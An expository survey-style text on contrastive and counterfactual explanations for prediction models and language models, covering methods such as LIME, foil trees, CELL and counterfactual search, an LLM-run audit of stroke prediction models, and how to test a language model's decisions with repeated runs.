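The safest approach is to let the person name the foil. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an email program that sorted messages into folders and offered a menu of nine kinds of question. A user could pick the "Bankruptcy" folder, for instance, and ask why the program wouldn't file a message there. A menu works well when there are a few dozen possible outputs, but nobody could list all the replies a language model might have given.

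Some methods choose a default foil, such as the second most likely output. For the animal above, tiger and horse tie for second place, so the choice would be arbitrary. If the method chose tiger, someone who thought they were looking at a horse might be told "because it has hooves", which is also true of a horse.

In *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions* (2023), Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues instead use background data to infer what a person might have expected. One of their models predicts whether a childcare centre will accept a child. Among children who already have good childcare, 54% go on the waiting list and only 11% get priority, so someone who knew only that a child had good childcare would expect the waiting list. The model predicted priority for one such child. The explanation first acknowledges the expectation, then adds that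 children in this group are almost certain to get priority if their parents' employment is challenging and their own health is average. The researchers stress that the data make these expectations plausible, but a particular user may not share them.

A system that has to guess which alternative a person has in mind should at least state its guess. If it replies "zebra rather than tiger, because the animal has hooves", a person who was thinking of a horse can see the mistake and ask again.

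### Comparing the scores of fact and foil

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. Contrastive attribution does the same for the difference between two outputs, as in the last two columns of the table. Jacovi and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks whose weights they can read. Such a classifier turns its input into a list of numbers, h, and its last layer computes each label's score by multiplying h by that label's own weights, w. The difference is then

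score of fact − score of foil = (w_fact − w_foil) · h

In the animal classifier, the weights on stripes, hooves and claws are (2, 2, 0) for zebra and (2, 0, 2) for tiger. Subtracting the tiger weights from the zebra weights gives (0, 2, −2), so stripes don't affect the choice between the two, while hooves count towards zebra and claws towards tiger. Jacovi and colleagues keep only the part of h that lies along this difference. The rest contributes equally to both scores.

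To find out which parts of the input matter, they remove one at a time and see how much this changes the fact's share of the probability:

share = P(fact) / (P(fact) + P(foil))

If the animal classifier makes each label's probability proportional to e^score, as neural networks usually do, zebra's share of the combined probability of zebra and tiger is 0.88. Without hooves, the two scores are equal, so the share falls to 0.50. Without stripes, zebra scores 2 and tiger scores 0, so the share stays at 0.88. Someone without the weights can also make this calculation if the interface returns the probabilities of both labels.

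The choice of foil can reveal a bias that appears in only some comparisons. Jacovi and colleagues tested a classifier that assigns each biography to one of 27 professions. When it answered "paralegal", masking the person's name and pronouns lowered paralegal's share against attorney by an average of 10.5 percentage points, but its share against composer by only 0.02 points. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. The classifier apparently used gender to distinguish paralegals from attorneys, though names can also reveal other things, such as ethnicity.

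Removing one part of the input at a time misses causes that can substitute for each other. If either of two phrases is enough to identify a paralegal, removing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Masking text can also distort the predictions of a model that wasn't trained on masked text. Jacovi and colleagues avoided this by using a model that was, but outsiders can't choose how a commercial model is trained.

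With a language model, the fact can be the next word and the foil another word the model might have written. For example, "keys" would explain why a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explain such choices by erasing words from the input. This can take too many runs on long inputs, so they also use gradients, which estimate each word's influence but require access to the model's weights. Both methods explain the choice of a single word, but not why a whole reply recommended surgery rather than medication.

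### Imitating the model around one case

Someone with only query access can build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque one. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does this for a small region around one case. It generates many variants of the case, records the opaque model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The fit minimizes

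Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, g is the surrogate and x′ is a variant. The weight π(x′) is larger for variants that are closer to the original case, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features in the formula. On the zebra score, LIME would ideally give stripes and hooves a weight of 2 each. Fitting g to the difference between the zebra and tiger scores would make the answer contrastive.

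The result depends on how wide a region counts as close. Suppose a model estimates that health risk is lowest at a medium body weight, and a slightly underweight patient asks about their risk. A surrogate fitted to people of nearly the same weight would correctly indicate that gaining weight lowers the risk, but one fitted to a region that included many overweight people could indicate the opposite. LIME also generates its variants at random, so two runs can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

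The foil tree is a surrogate designed for why-not questions. In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to separate the foil from every other output near the case. They find the endpoint, or leaf, that contains the case, and then the nearest leaf labelled as the foil. The explanation consists of the tests on which the paths to these two leaves differ. To explain why the output was zebra rather than horse, a tree might test first for hooves and then for stripes. Both paths pass the first test but differ at the second, so the explanation is stripes.

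The researchers tried the method on three small datasets (flowers, diabetes and heart disease) with four types of model. The explanations contained 1.33 tests on average, and the trees' agreement with the models averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But on the diabetes data, the method sometimes found no difference to report. The nearest foil leaf may also cover only a few cases or classify them badly. The researchers always used the second most likely output as the foil and did not test the explanations on people.

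A surrogate that is right about one case can mislead someone who applies it to another. For the refused applicant with an income of 40, a tree could correctly show that the credit model would approve a debt of at most 15. If an applicant with an income of 30 relied on the same rule, the model would still refuse them at a debt of 15, because the log-odds would be 3 − 3 − 1 = −1.

A dishonest owner can also exploit these methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a biased classifier whose explanations from LIME, or the related method SHAP, look harmless. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to make these methods harder to fool. A regulator who suspects discrimination should therefore compare the system's decisions on real cases as well, and not rely on a harmless-looking explanation.

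### Features that are missing

The absence of a feature can also be a reason for an output. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce a contrastive explanation method. The method looks for a small set of features whose presence is enough to produce the output ("pertinent positives") and a small set whose absence is necessary for it ("pertinent negatives").

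The search for missing features looks for an addition, δ, that minimizes

c × loss + β × Σ|δ| + Σδ² + γ × reconstruction error

loss = max(score of the original label − highest other score, −κ)

The loss falls until another label leads by a margin of κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. The last term discourages unrealistic inputs by penalizing any that an autoencoder rebuilds badly. An autoencoder is a network that has learned to compress and rebuild typical examples. The constants c, β and γ set how much each term counts.

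For the striped, hoofed animal, the missing feature that matters is claws, because adding them would tie tiger with zebra at 4. The present features that matter are stripes and hooves together, because either one alone would leave zebra tied with another label.

This method doesn't let the person choose the foil. It moves towards whichever other label is easiest to reach, and it can only add features. No addition could turn this animal into a horse, because the zebra score would still be at least 4 and the horse score only 2. Someone who asked "why not a horse?" would get an answer about claws. The list of present features would include stripes, but wouldn't identify them as the reason the animal isn't a horse.

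Someone also has to decide what value counts as absent. In the researchers' images of handwritten digits, a black pixel counts as absent, but an applicant's income has no obvious blank value.

The original search uses gradients, so it needs access to the network's internals. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) adapts it to models that can only be queried. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual.

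### Explaining a language model from its text

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels to compare. In *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) instead use a score that compares two replies, such as how strongly the second contradicts the first or how much less helpful it is. Their method, CELL, looks for the smallest edit to the prompt that pushes this score past a threshold. It masks a few words, uses another language model to fill the gap, runs the edited prompt and scores the reply, then builds on the most promising edits. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was given a question about right-wing conservatism and replied that political trends are complex. When the question was about conservatism in general, the model gave the opposite answer.

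CELL needs only query access, but it can take many queries. The simplest version edits each of the n pieces of a prompt in turn, keeps the best edit, and repeats with the remaining pieces. In the worst case this takes n + (n − 1) + ... + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 queries, which is 210 for a 20-word prompt and 125,250 for a 500-word document if each word is a piece. The full version caps the number of queries, and in tests on summarization the number it used levelled off as the documents got longer.

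When CELL edited 500 prompts about moral questions one word at a time, it found a contradictory reply from Llama 3.1 8B for 58% of them. Editing three words at a time raised this to 68%, but the edits then amounted to 32% of the prompt's length instead of 19%, and edits that large do little to isolate a cause.

Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with asking a language model to rewrite the prompt so that the reply would change. By a separate measure, replies to CELL's edited prompts contradicted the original reply at least 75% of the time, compared with at most 15% for the language model's rewrites. This comparison favours CELL because it tries many edits and selects them with the same kind of contradiction classifier that scored the results.

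Some of the contradictions may also be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time and CELL uses only one reply to each edited prompt. It takes several runs of both the original and edited prompts to show that the word "right-wing" mattered.

CELL's explanations have not been tested on people. Luss and colleagues used language models as judges, arguing that people can't predict a language model's reply. But people could try to predict something simpler, such as whether another edit would also reverse the answer.

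### Planning again with the foil

An automated planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using a description of what each action requires and changes. Krarup and colleagues answer why-not questions about a plan by adding the foil, the alternative the user asked about, to the problem as a constraint. The same planner solves the new problem, and the user compares the new plan with the original.

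Suppose a planner sends a van to the hospital and then the school, a 50-minute trip, and the dispatcher asks why the van doesn't go to the school first. The method adds the constraint that the school must come first and runs the planner again. If the new plan takes 65 minutes, the dispatcher is told that going to the school first would take 15 minutes longer. The dispatcher can then add another constraint, such as avoiding the motorway, and compare again.

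To find out what people ask about plans, the researchers showed 15 participants three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". The method can handle 151 of the 168. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why the plan used an action rather than not using it. Another 35 asked why it used one action rather than another in a particular situation.

The planner can remain opaque, but the questioner must be able to add constraints to its problem and use the planner's names for actions and objects. The answer shows a consequence of the foil without necessarily explaining it. The dispatcher learns that going to the school first adds 15 minutes, but may have to work out from the plans that the van would get stuck in traffic. If the forced plan is shorter, the dispatcher has found a flaw in the original. If the planner returns no plan, the foil may be impossible,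 or the planner may have run out of time.

### Following an action to its reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding good results. The agent learns which action to take in each situation, but often has no model of what its actions do, so replanning may not be possible. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds a causal model to explain the agent's behaviour. A person draws a graph of which variables affect which others, and labels each link with the action that activates it. During training, the system learns equations for the size of each effect.

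To explain an action, the method follows the links from that action to the reward. For a why-not question, it also uses the equations to simulate the conditions in which the alternative action would have been the right choice, and reports how they differ from the actual conditions. In the strategy game StarCraft II, someone might ask why an agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. In the researchers' example, the agent has one supply depot, but the conditions for building a barracks include having three. The reply is that more supply depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. It leaves out the numbers, so the person doesn't learn that three depots would have been enough.

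The explanation describes how actions affect the game, which may not be how the agent chose them. An agent might have learned to build depots because of some quirk in its training, and the causal model would still give a sensible strategic reason. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) reports that the equations predicted the agent's actions poorly in some tasks. A follow-up by Madumal's team, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a decision tree that represents the agent's own choices. The original method also depends on a person drawing the right graph, though *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later work that learns the graph from data.

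### Selecting causes and wording the answer

Comparison with the foil may still leave too many causes to report. LIME limits the number of features in its formula, and Madumal's method keeps only the first and last links of a causal chain. Such rules keep answers short but can leave out most of the explanation. Suppose one word in a document adds 0.5 to the difference between two labels, and twenty others add 0.1 each. An answer that names only the first word accounts for 0.5 of a total of 2.5, or a fifth of the difference. If the answer also stated that share, the reader would know that the other words together mattered more.

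The wording can also make an answer easier to follow. Maruf and colleagues turn probabilities into phrases such as "a great deal more likely" and "almost certain", and give the percentages in brackets. Kulesza's email program displayed how important each word was to a folder, and users could correct the program by changing the display. This worked because the display showed the program's own weights. Changing the weights in a LIME explanation would alter the surrogate but not the opaque system's decisions.

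## Counterfactual queries on prediction models

Anyone who can rerun a prediction model can test an explanation of its output. If LIME lists debt as the main reason for a refusal, a loan officer can lower the debt figure in the input, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. This what-if query requires no explanation method. Most prediction models return the same output for the same input, so one rerun is enough, whereas a language model may need a hundred.

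Several what-if queries can show how an input affects the output. The applicant from the credit example has an income of 40 and a debt of 20 (in thousands), and the lender's model gives them a 0.27 chance of repayment. At incomes of 45, 50 and 55, the chance would be 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62. But these figures hold only for a debt of 20, and checking every combination of inputs quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. With ten values per input, two inputs have 100 combinations and ten inputs have ten billion. A person who wants a particular output, such as an approval, needs a faster way to find a change that produces it.

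### Searching for a different output

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual search as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Each explanation states that the model returned one score because certain inputs had certain values, and would have returned another if those inputs alone had been different. A lender can give such an explanation without disclosing its formula, and the applicant doesn't have to understand the formula to use the explanation.

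The search looks for a changed input, x′, that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, y′ is the chosen output, and d is the distance from the original input x. The number λ sets how much it matters to reach the chosen output. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

For the refused applicant, suppose f is the log-odds of repayment, y′ is 0, only income may change, and the distance is the change in income divided by 15. With λ at 0.3, any change in income adds more distance than it takes off the weighted gap between f and y′, so the best income is still 40. The best income rises to 46.7 when λ is 1, 49.7 when λ is 10 and 49.97 when λ is 100. It approaches the boundary at 50 without reaching it, so a practical search has to aim slightly past the boundary.

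The optimization software that trains a model by adjusting its weights to reduce an error on fixed data can also run this search, by adjusting the input while the weights stay fixed. The search follows the slope of the output downhill, so it can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest. Wachter and colleagues therefore start it from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative answers.

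### Which change is smallest?

The distance term decides which change the search returns. Suppose incomes in the lender's data typically vary by about 15 and debts by about 5. Here are the nearest approved points under four ways of measuring distance:

| How the search measures distance | Nearest approved point |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, in thousands | Debt of 15, same income |
| Straight line, in thousands | Income of 42, debt of 16 |
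| Sum of the changes, each divided by its typical spread | Income of 50, same debt |
| Straight line, each change divided by its typical spread | Income of 46.9, debt of 18.5 |

In thousands, lowering the debt by 5 is a smaller change than raising income by 10. After scaling, the debt change is 5/5 = 1 and the income change is 10/15 = 0.67, so the income change is smaller. None of the four measures reflects what this applicant would find easiest. A typical spread of 15 means incomes differ a lot between customers, which doesn't make it easier for one customer to earn 10 more.

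Wachter and colleagues recommend the third measure as a first choice. They divide the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, the median distance of its values from their median. Adding up the changes without squaring them tends to produce answers that alter only a few inputs.

They showed how much the choice of distance measure matters on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for the change that would give each student an average predicted grade. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search using squared changes in raw units returned an impossible grade average of 8.4, because raising the grade average by a few points counted as a smaller change than raising the exam score by fifteen. With the recommended measure, the search left the grade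 average unchanged and returned an exam score of 34.9.

The network's designers had coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the search at first returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the nearer answer. The corrected answers for both black students changed their race to white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. But an answer that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one of many possible changes.

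### Searching with queries alone

Following the slope requires the model's weights or a good estimate of the slope. Someone who can only send inputs and read decisions can look for the boundary by sampling. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, do this with a method called Growing Spheres:

1. Generate random points in a small ball around the original input, and run the model on each.
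2. If any point gets a different output, halve the radius and repeat until none does.
3. Sample from thin shells further and further out until a point gets a different output, and keep the nearest such point.
4. Undo its changes one at a time, starting with the smallest, for as long as the output stays different.

The last step shortens the answer but can miss simpler ones. For the refused applicant, the sampling would end near an income of 42 and a debt of 16, both in thousands. Undoing the income change leaves a debt of 16 and a log-odds of −0.2, which is a refusal, so the method keeps both changes. It never tries a slightly larger debt change, though reducing the debt to 15 would have been enough on its own.

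An evolutionary search starts with a set of altered inputs and runs the model on all of them. It keeps the most promising, combines and randomly alters them to make a new set, and repeats. With 50 inputs per round, 30 rounds take 1,500 queries.

*ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) reduces the number of queries by choosing each one with a statistical surrogate, a model fitted to the decisions seen so far. The surrogate estimates the chance of an approval at every point and how uncertain that estimate is. ACE then queries the point expected to bring the most progress towards a near counterfactual. Guerrero and Rojas compared ACE with Growing Spheres, an evolutionary method called MOC, and BayCon, which also uses a surrogate, using each method to explain 100 cases per dataset. The distances below are straight-line distances in standard deviations.

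| Method | Diabetes: queries | Diabetes: distance | Blood: queries | Blood: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 72 | 2.46 | 63 | 1.83 |
| BayCon | 1,239 | 2.04 | 1,091 | 0.82 |
| MOC | 1,753 | 2.09 | 504 | 1.80 |
| Growing Spheres | 27,463 | 3.20 | 30,633 | 0.65 |

ACE needed far fewer queries, but on the Blood data its changes were more than twice as large as those from BayCon or Growing Spheres. Repeated runs on one case from a dataset of German credit applications showed a similar trade-off. ACE used 68 queries on average and BayCon 973, but BayCon's counterfactual was only 1.0 from the original case in raw units, while ACE's averaged 7.5. MOC found a valid counterfactual in only 35% of its runs on that case. These are the inventors' own tests, and their overall score gives the most weight to the number of queries. ACE's larger changes may be worth accepting for an outsider who pays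 for each query, but a lender that can run its own model for almost nothing has little reason to accept them.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest change. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) says this of its own evolutionary search and the four methods it was compared with. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no change would work. Guarantees are possible for restricted kinds of model, such as monotone models, in which raising an input can only move the output in one direction. *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) treats a monotone model as a huge decision tree and explores only the branches close to the one the original input follows, which is enough to find all the best counterfactuals.

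### Answers a person could use

A nearest counterfactual can be useless to the person who receives it, even if it is true of the model. For example, an applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 10 has a log-odds of −2.2, and if only debt may change, the search returns a debt of −1. Researchers have responded by adding requirements for counterfactuals. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) lists ten, including the original ones that the change should be small, alter few inputs and reach the chosen output.

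The simplest addition is to offer several different answers. An applicant who can't earn more may be able to repay some debt, and listing both options lets them choose. A list also helps when the nearest answer would require changing something fixed, such as the length of a past job.

A plausible answer resembles real cases. In image recognition, the nearest counterfactual is often the original picture with changes too faint to see, because the model behaves oddly on inputs slightly unlike any real image. Wachter and colleagues conclude that coming from a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original. ACE rejects candidates that are much more isolated than the known data points around them. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) instead trains an autoencoder on real cases and searches among its compressed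 descriptions, so that the results resemble the data.

Laugel and colleagues take the opposite view of absurd answers. They aim to describe the classifier, including any absurd inputs that would change its output. This makes sense for a developer looking for faults, but an applicant can't use an absurd answer.

An actionable answer includes only changes that the person can make. The search can hold birthplace fixed and allow age only to increase, but someone has to write these rules by hand, because the data don't show which inputs a person controls.

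Rules like these make the advice better but can hide discrimination. The model would have given one of the black law students an average prediction if the student had an exam score of 33.5 and were of a different race. A search that held race fixed would return only a higher exam score, so the student would not learn that race had affected the prediction. A lender might therefore hold race fixed when it advises applicants, but an auditor should let it vary.

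### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

Suppose the refused applicant borrows 5 from a brother to pay down the debt on record. The recorded debt is now 15, and the model gives a 0.5 chance of repayment, so the lender approves the loan. But the applicant owes as much in total as before. If the model's original estimate was right, the real chance of repayment is still about 0.27, and the lender has approved a loan it meant to refuse.

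The model learned how repayment varies with recorded debt among past customers. That is enough to predict repayment, but not to determine how changing someone's recorded debt would affect it. People with small debts may repay more often partly because they have steady jobs, and paying off a debt doesn't give someone a steady job.

One of Wachter and colleagues' examples carries the same risk. They tell one woman that a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3 would have given her a risk score of 0.51 from a network that predicts diabetes. A patient might read this as a treatment goal, but it describes only what the network would return for a different test result. Whether changing that result would prevent the disease is a medical question.

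The condition that all other inputs stay the same can also fail in practice. Suppose the applicant takes a job that pays 10 more, but needs a car loan of 5 to get to work. Income is now 50 and debt 25, so the log-odds is 5 − 5 − 1 = −1, the same as before. The counterfactual was correct about the model, but only if debt stayed the same.

*Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera with the requirement that a counterfactual should respect the causes that produced the data. A search that did so would account for the car loan. Wachter and colleagues chose not to require a causal model, because an accurate one is hard to build and to explain. They add that people can use counterfactuals to check their records. If applicants who owe 15 are told that a debt of 15 would have led to approval, they know that the lender's figure of 20 is wrong.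 This check doesn't need a causal model, because correcting one error in a record doesn't affect the other entries. But a lender that advises people on what to do next should know which changes would actually make them more likely to repay.

### When the model changes

An applicant may need a year to act on a counterfactual, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. If the new formula has a constant of −1.3 instead of −1, an applicant who has raised their income to 50 gets a log-odds of −0.3 and is refused again.

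Nearest counterfactuals are especially fragile because they lie on the boundary. If retraining is as likely to tighten the rule at that point as to relax it, about half of retrainings would invalidate the advice. Even if the model hasn't changed, an applicant who falls slightly short of the target, for example with an income of 49, still gets a refusal.

*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) starts from an ordinary counterfactual and samples outward from it, much as Growing Spheres does. Each new candidate must produce the chosen output and pass a test of whether it would still do so after the model changes. The method returns the closest candidate that meets both conditions.

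Sokol and colleagues propose using the model's uncertainty to choose the counterfactual. Their method needs several models trained on the same data, and they used 20 neural networks. Epistemic uncertainty is high where the networks disagree, usually because there were few training cases nearby. A counterfactual there is less plausible, and new data could easily move the boundary. Aleatoric uncertainty is high where similar cases had different outcomes, so a counterfactual there would be ambiguous. A counterfactual with low uncertainty of both kinds therefore meets several of the added requirements.

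The search begins by raising the probability of the chosen output while keeping epistemic uncertainty low. Once that probability reaches 0.5, the search also starts to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. It measures both over random points around each candidate, not just at the candidate itself, so that a small error in following the advice should do less harm.

The tests compared two versions of the method with four existing methods on nine datasets. The version that used uncertainty alone was better at reaching the chosen output and avoiding ambiguous areas, but its changes were large. Adding a penalty for distance made the changes smaller and more plausible but made the results on the other two measures somewhat worse. Overall, this version did about as well as the best existing method. The results varied between datasets, and the tests left out all inputs that weren't continuous numbers. The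 method needs the slope of each network's output, so a lender could use it, but an outsider who can only query the model could not.

Safer advice requires applicants to change more. With debt at 20, the lender's formula gives the refused applicant a 0.5 chance of repayment at an income of 50, but a 0.8 chance requires an income of about 64. The formula's probability is also a poor measure of safety because it keeps rising with income, even at incomes that no past customer had. Sokol's team therefore relies on disagreement between models. A lender could avoid much of the problem by promising to honour its advice for a year, so that it would bear the risk of retraining instead of the applicant.

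### Models built to mislead

The owner of a model can also design it to produce misleading counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) trains models that look fair to an auditor but give one group a much easier route to approval. The method works against searches that use gradient descent from the original input and stop at the first local minimum they reach. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), a companion paper, describes how the owner shapes the model so that a small, secret shift in the starting point leads the search to a different minimum.

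An auditor who runs the search on the original applications finds that both groups need changes of similar size. The owner then adds the secret shift to the favoured group's applications, and the search returns much smaller changes for that group. In experiments on loan and violent-crime data, the shift made the changes for some groups up to 20 times smaller.

Each counterfactual the auditor receives still produces the other output, but it only appears to be the smallest change that would. The auditor can look for smaller changes by running the model on closer points, starting the search from slightly different inputs, or using a sampling method that doesn't follow the slope. Growing Spheres should be harder to fool because it samples in every direction, though it can still miss a narrow region when there are many input variables.

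A dishonest owner may have a simpler method. A lender that prefers not to approve an applicant can choose the distance measure that returns the change that is hardest to make, and truthfully tell the applicant that an income of 50 would have been enough.

### An audit of 32 stroke models

Enough well-chosen what-if queries can also reveal faults in a model as a whole. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026), Liu and Yang tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find faults this way. They trained eight models on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Some predicted death within six months, and the others predicted death or dependency at six months. The models were logistic regressions, boosted decision trees, neural networks, and explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input and a few combined effects.

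They then made three flawed copies of each model, 24 in all, with one planted flaw per copy:

- **Under-prediction:** the copy lowered the log-odds by 1 for a particular group, such as women with a severe type of stroke. This turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- **Reversal:** a known risk factor, such as drowsiness, had the opposite of its normal effect.
- **Implausible step:** the log-odds jumped or dropped by 1 at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

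GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which had planted flaws. It could write code to run a model on many invented patients at once, but it saw only the predictions. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 runs of code. What-if queries can expose flaws of this kind. For example, switching an invented patient from alert to drowsy should raise the predicted risk, so if it drops, that indicates the model has the effect reversed.

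Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same model and involved the weakest of the reversed risk factors. The three audits of each model always had the same outcome, so the result is better counted as 23 successes out of 24, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws found all 24. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and gave it a list of established risk factors that Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. But Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

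Astra also wrote a surrogate formula for each model, with a mean R² of 0.976, so the formulas reproduced on average 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds. An analyst's simpler surrogates reached 0.959. Astra's formulas differed from the models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, or about 3 percentage points for a patient near 50% risk. But they were hardly readable, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 in the analyst's.

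Astra also reported far more problems than Liu and Yang had planted. Of its 1,132 reports, 1,089 could be checked by program, and 60% of those failed. To pass, a reported step or group difference had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds, which is enough to raise a 50% risk to 56%. A reported reversal had to appear in the model's average behaviour. The 655 failures were mostly not inventions:

| What the failed report described | Reports |
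|---|---|
| A real effect, at least half the reported size but below 0.25 | 412 |
| Behaviour that held for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Something the check could not find in the model | 164 |

Most of the reports were of steps. The predictions of boosted trees and explainable boosting machines rise and fall in many small steps by design, so Astra found many steps that are real but hardly matter. Liu and Yang devised the table's categories after seeing the results, so the exact split is less reliable than the overall failure rate.

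Someone reading these reports would still have trouble telling a faulty model from a sound one. When Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of those the first problem listed wasn't in the model. A program that checks every report against the model would remove many of these false alarms and require only more queries.

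Access to the weights made almost no difference. When Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks, the mean R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 through queries alone. This is a small comparison, but their earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026) found the same with networks trained on simulated patients. In that experiment, all three audits with the weights and all three without found a group whose deaths were under-recorded in the training data. Astra could also read weights directly, without running code, but this became unreliable at about 3,500 weights.

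This seems to conflict with the experiment by Gulati and Wunder, in which access to a language model's internals helped predict its errors, but the tasks are quite different. A stroke model with 25 inputs always gives the same output for the same patient, so enough queries can reveal nearly everything it computes. Whether a language model's answer is correct depends on facts that more queries may never reveal.

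An accurate description of a model may not be true of patients. Liu and Yang asked Astra to list unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected, and tested them on patients who had joined the trial later. Of 601 relationships, 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Discarding those that didn't hold in the training data raised the figure to 33%, about the same as the 30% for a simple statistical scan without a language model. Most of the relationships that didn't hold in the later patients were probably noise that the models had learned from their training data and Astra had described correctly.

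## Counterfactual queries on language models and agents

What-if queries are harder to answer for language models than for prediction models. A language model's output varies between runs, and its input is text, so editing one sentence can change what the others mean.

### Comparing two rates

Suppose a lender uses a language model to read applicants' letters and recommend approval or refusal. One letter mentions a recent divorce, and a loan officer suspects it counts against the applicant. If the model approves the letter 30% of the time with the divorce in it and 50% of the time without, running each version once will produce the same recommendation half the time. In another 15% of cases, the model will approve only the version with the divorce, wrongly suggesting that mentioning it helps the applicant.

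The answer to the officer's question is therefore a difference between two rates, and the officer needs enough runs to measure it. The usual formula for the number of runs of each version is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 30% and 50%, the top of the fraction is (1.36 + 0.57)² = 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so the officer needs 93 runs of each version. Telling 40% from 50% takes about 390.

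These numbers assume that the officer tests one suspicion. Someone who tries 20 edits that make no difference has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that seems to matter, so a surprising result needs checking with a fresh set of runs. The result also applies only to this letter. To find out whether the model penalizes divorce in general, the officer would have to edit many letters.

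### Editing one suspected cause

A test of the officer's suspicion could go like this:

1. State the suspected cause and the effect it should have: mentioning the divorce lowers the approval rate.
2. Edit only that part, for example by changing "since my divorce" to "since my move".
3. Check that the rest of the letter still makes sense. A later mention of "my former wife" would have to change too.
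4. Run both versions 93 times with the same settings, and compare the approval rates.
5. Make a control edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the name of the applicant's street, and run that version 93 times as well.

If the control edit lowers the approval rate as much as the divorce does, the model is sensitive to small changes in general, and the officer has learned nothing about divorce. Replacing a phrase is usually better than deleting it, because a deletion also shortens the letter and may leave a gap in the story.

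Testing the parts of a prompt one at a time can miss how they combine. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) split the instructions to AI agents into three components and tested all eight combinations on seven open models, measuring how often each model called a tool. Including the requested operation made six models call tools less often, but it raised Mistral-7B's rate by 13.6 percentage points, from 7.5%, so a cause found in one model may have the opposite effect in another.

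### Letting a model write the edits

A person with no specific guess about what caused an output can search for an edit to the input that changes it. CELL does this for free-text replies, and other methods do it for text classifiers. The simplest of the classifier methods, FIZLE, prompts a language model to change the classifier's label with as small an edit as possible. CGG also gives the language model the quarter of the words that matter most to the classifier. Causal What-Ifs has the language model review and revise its edit.

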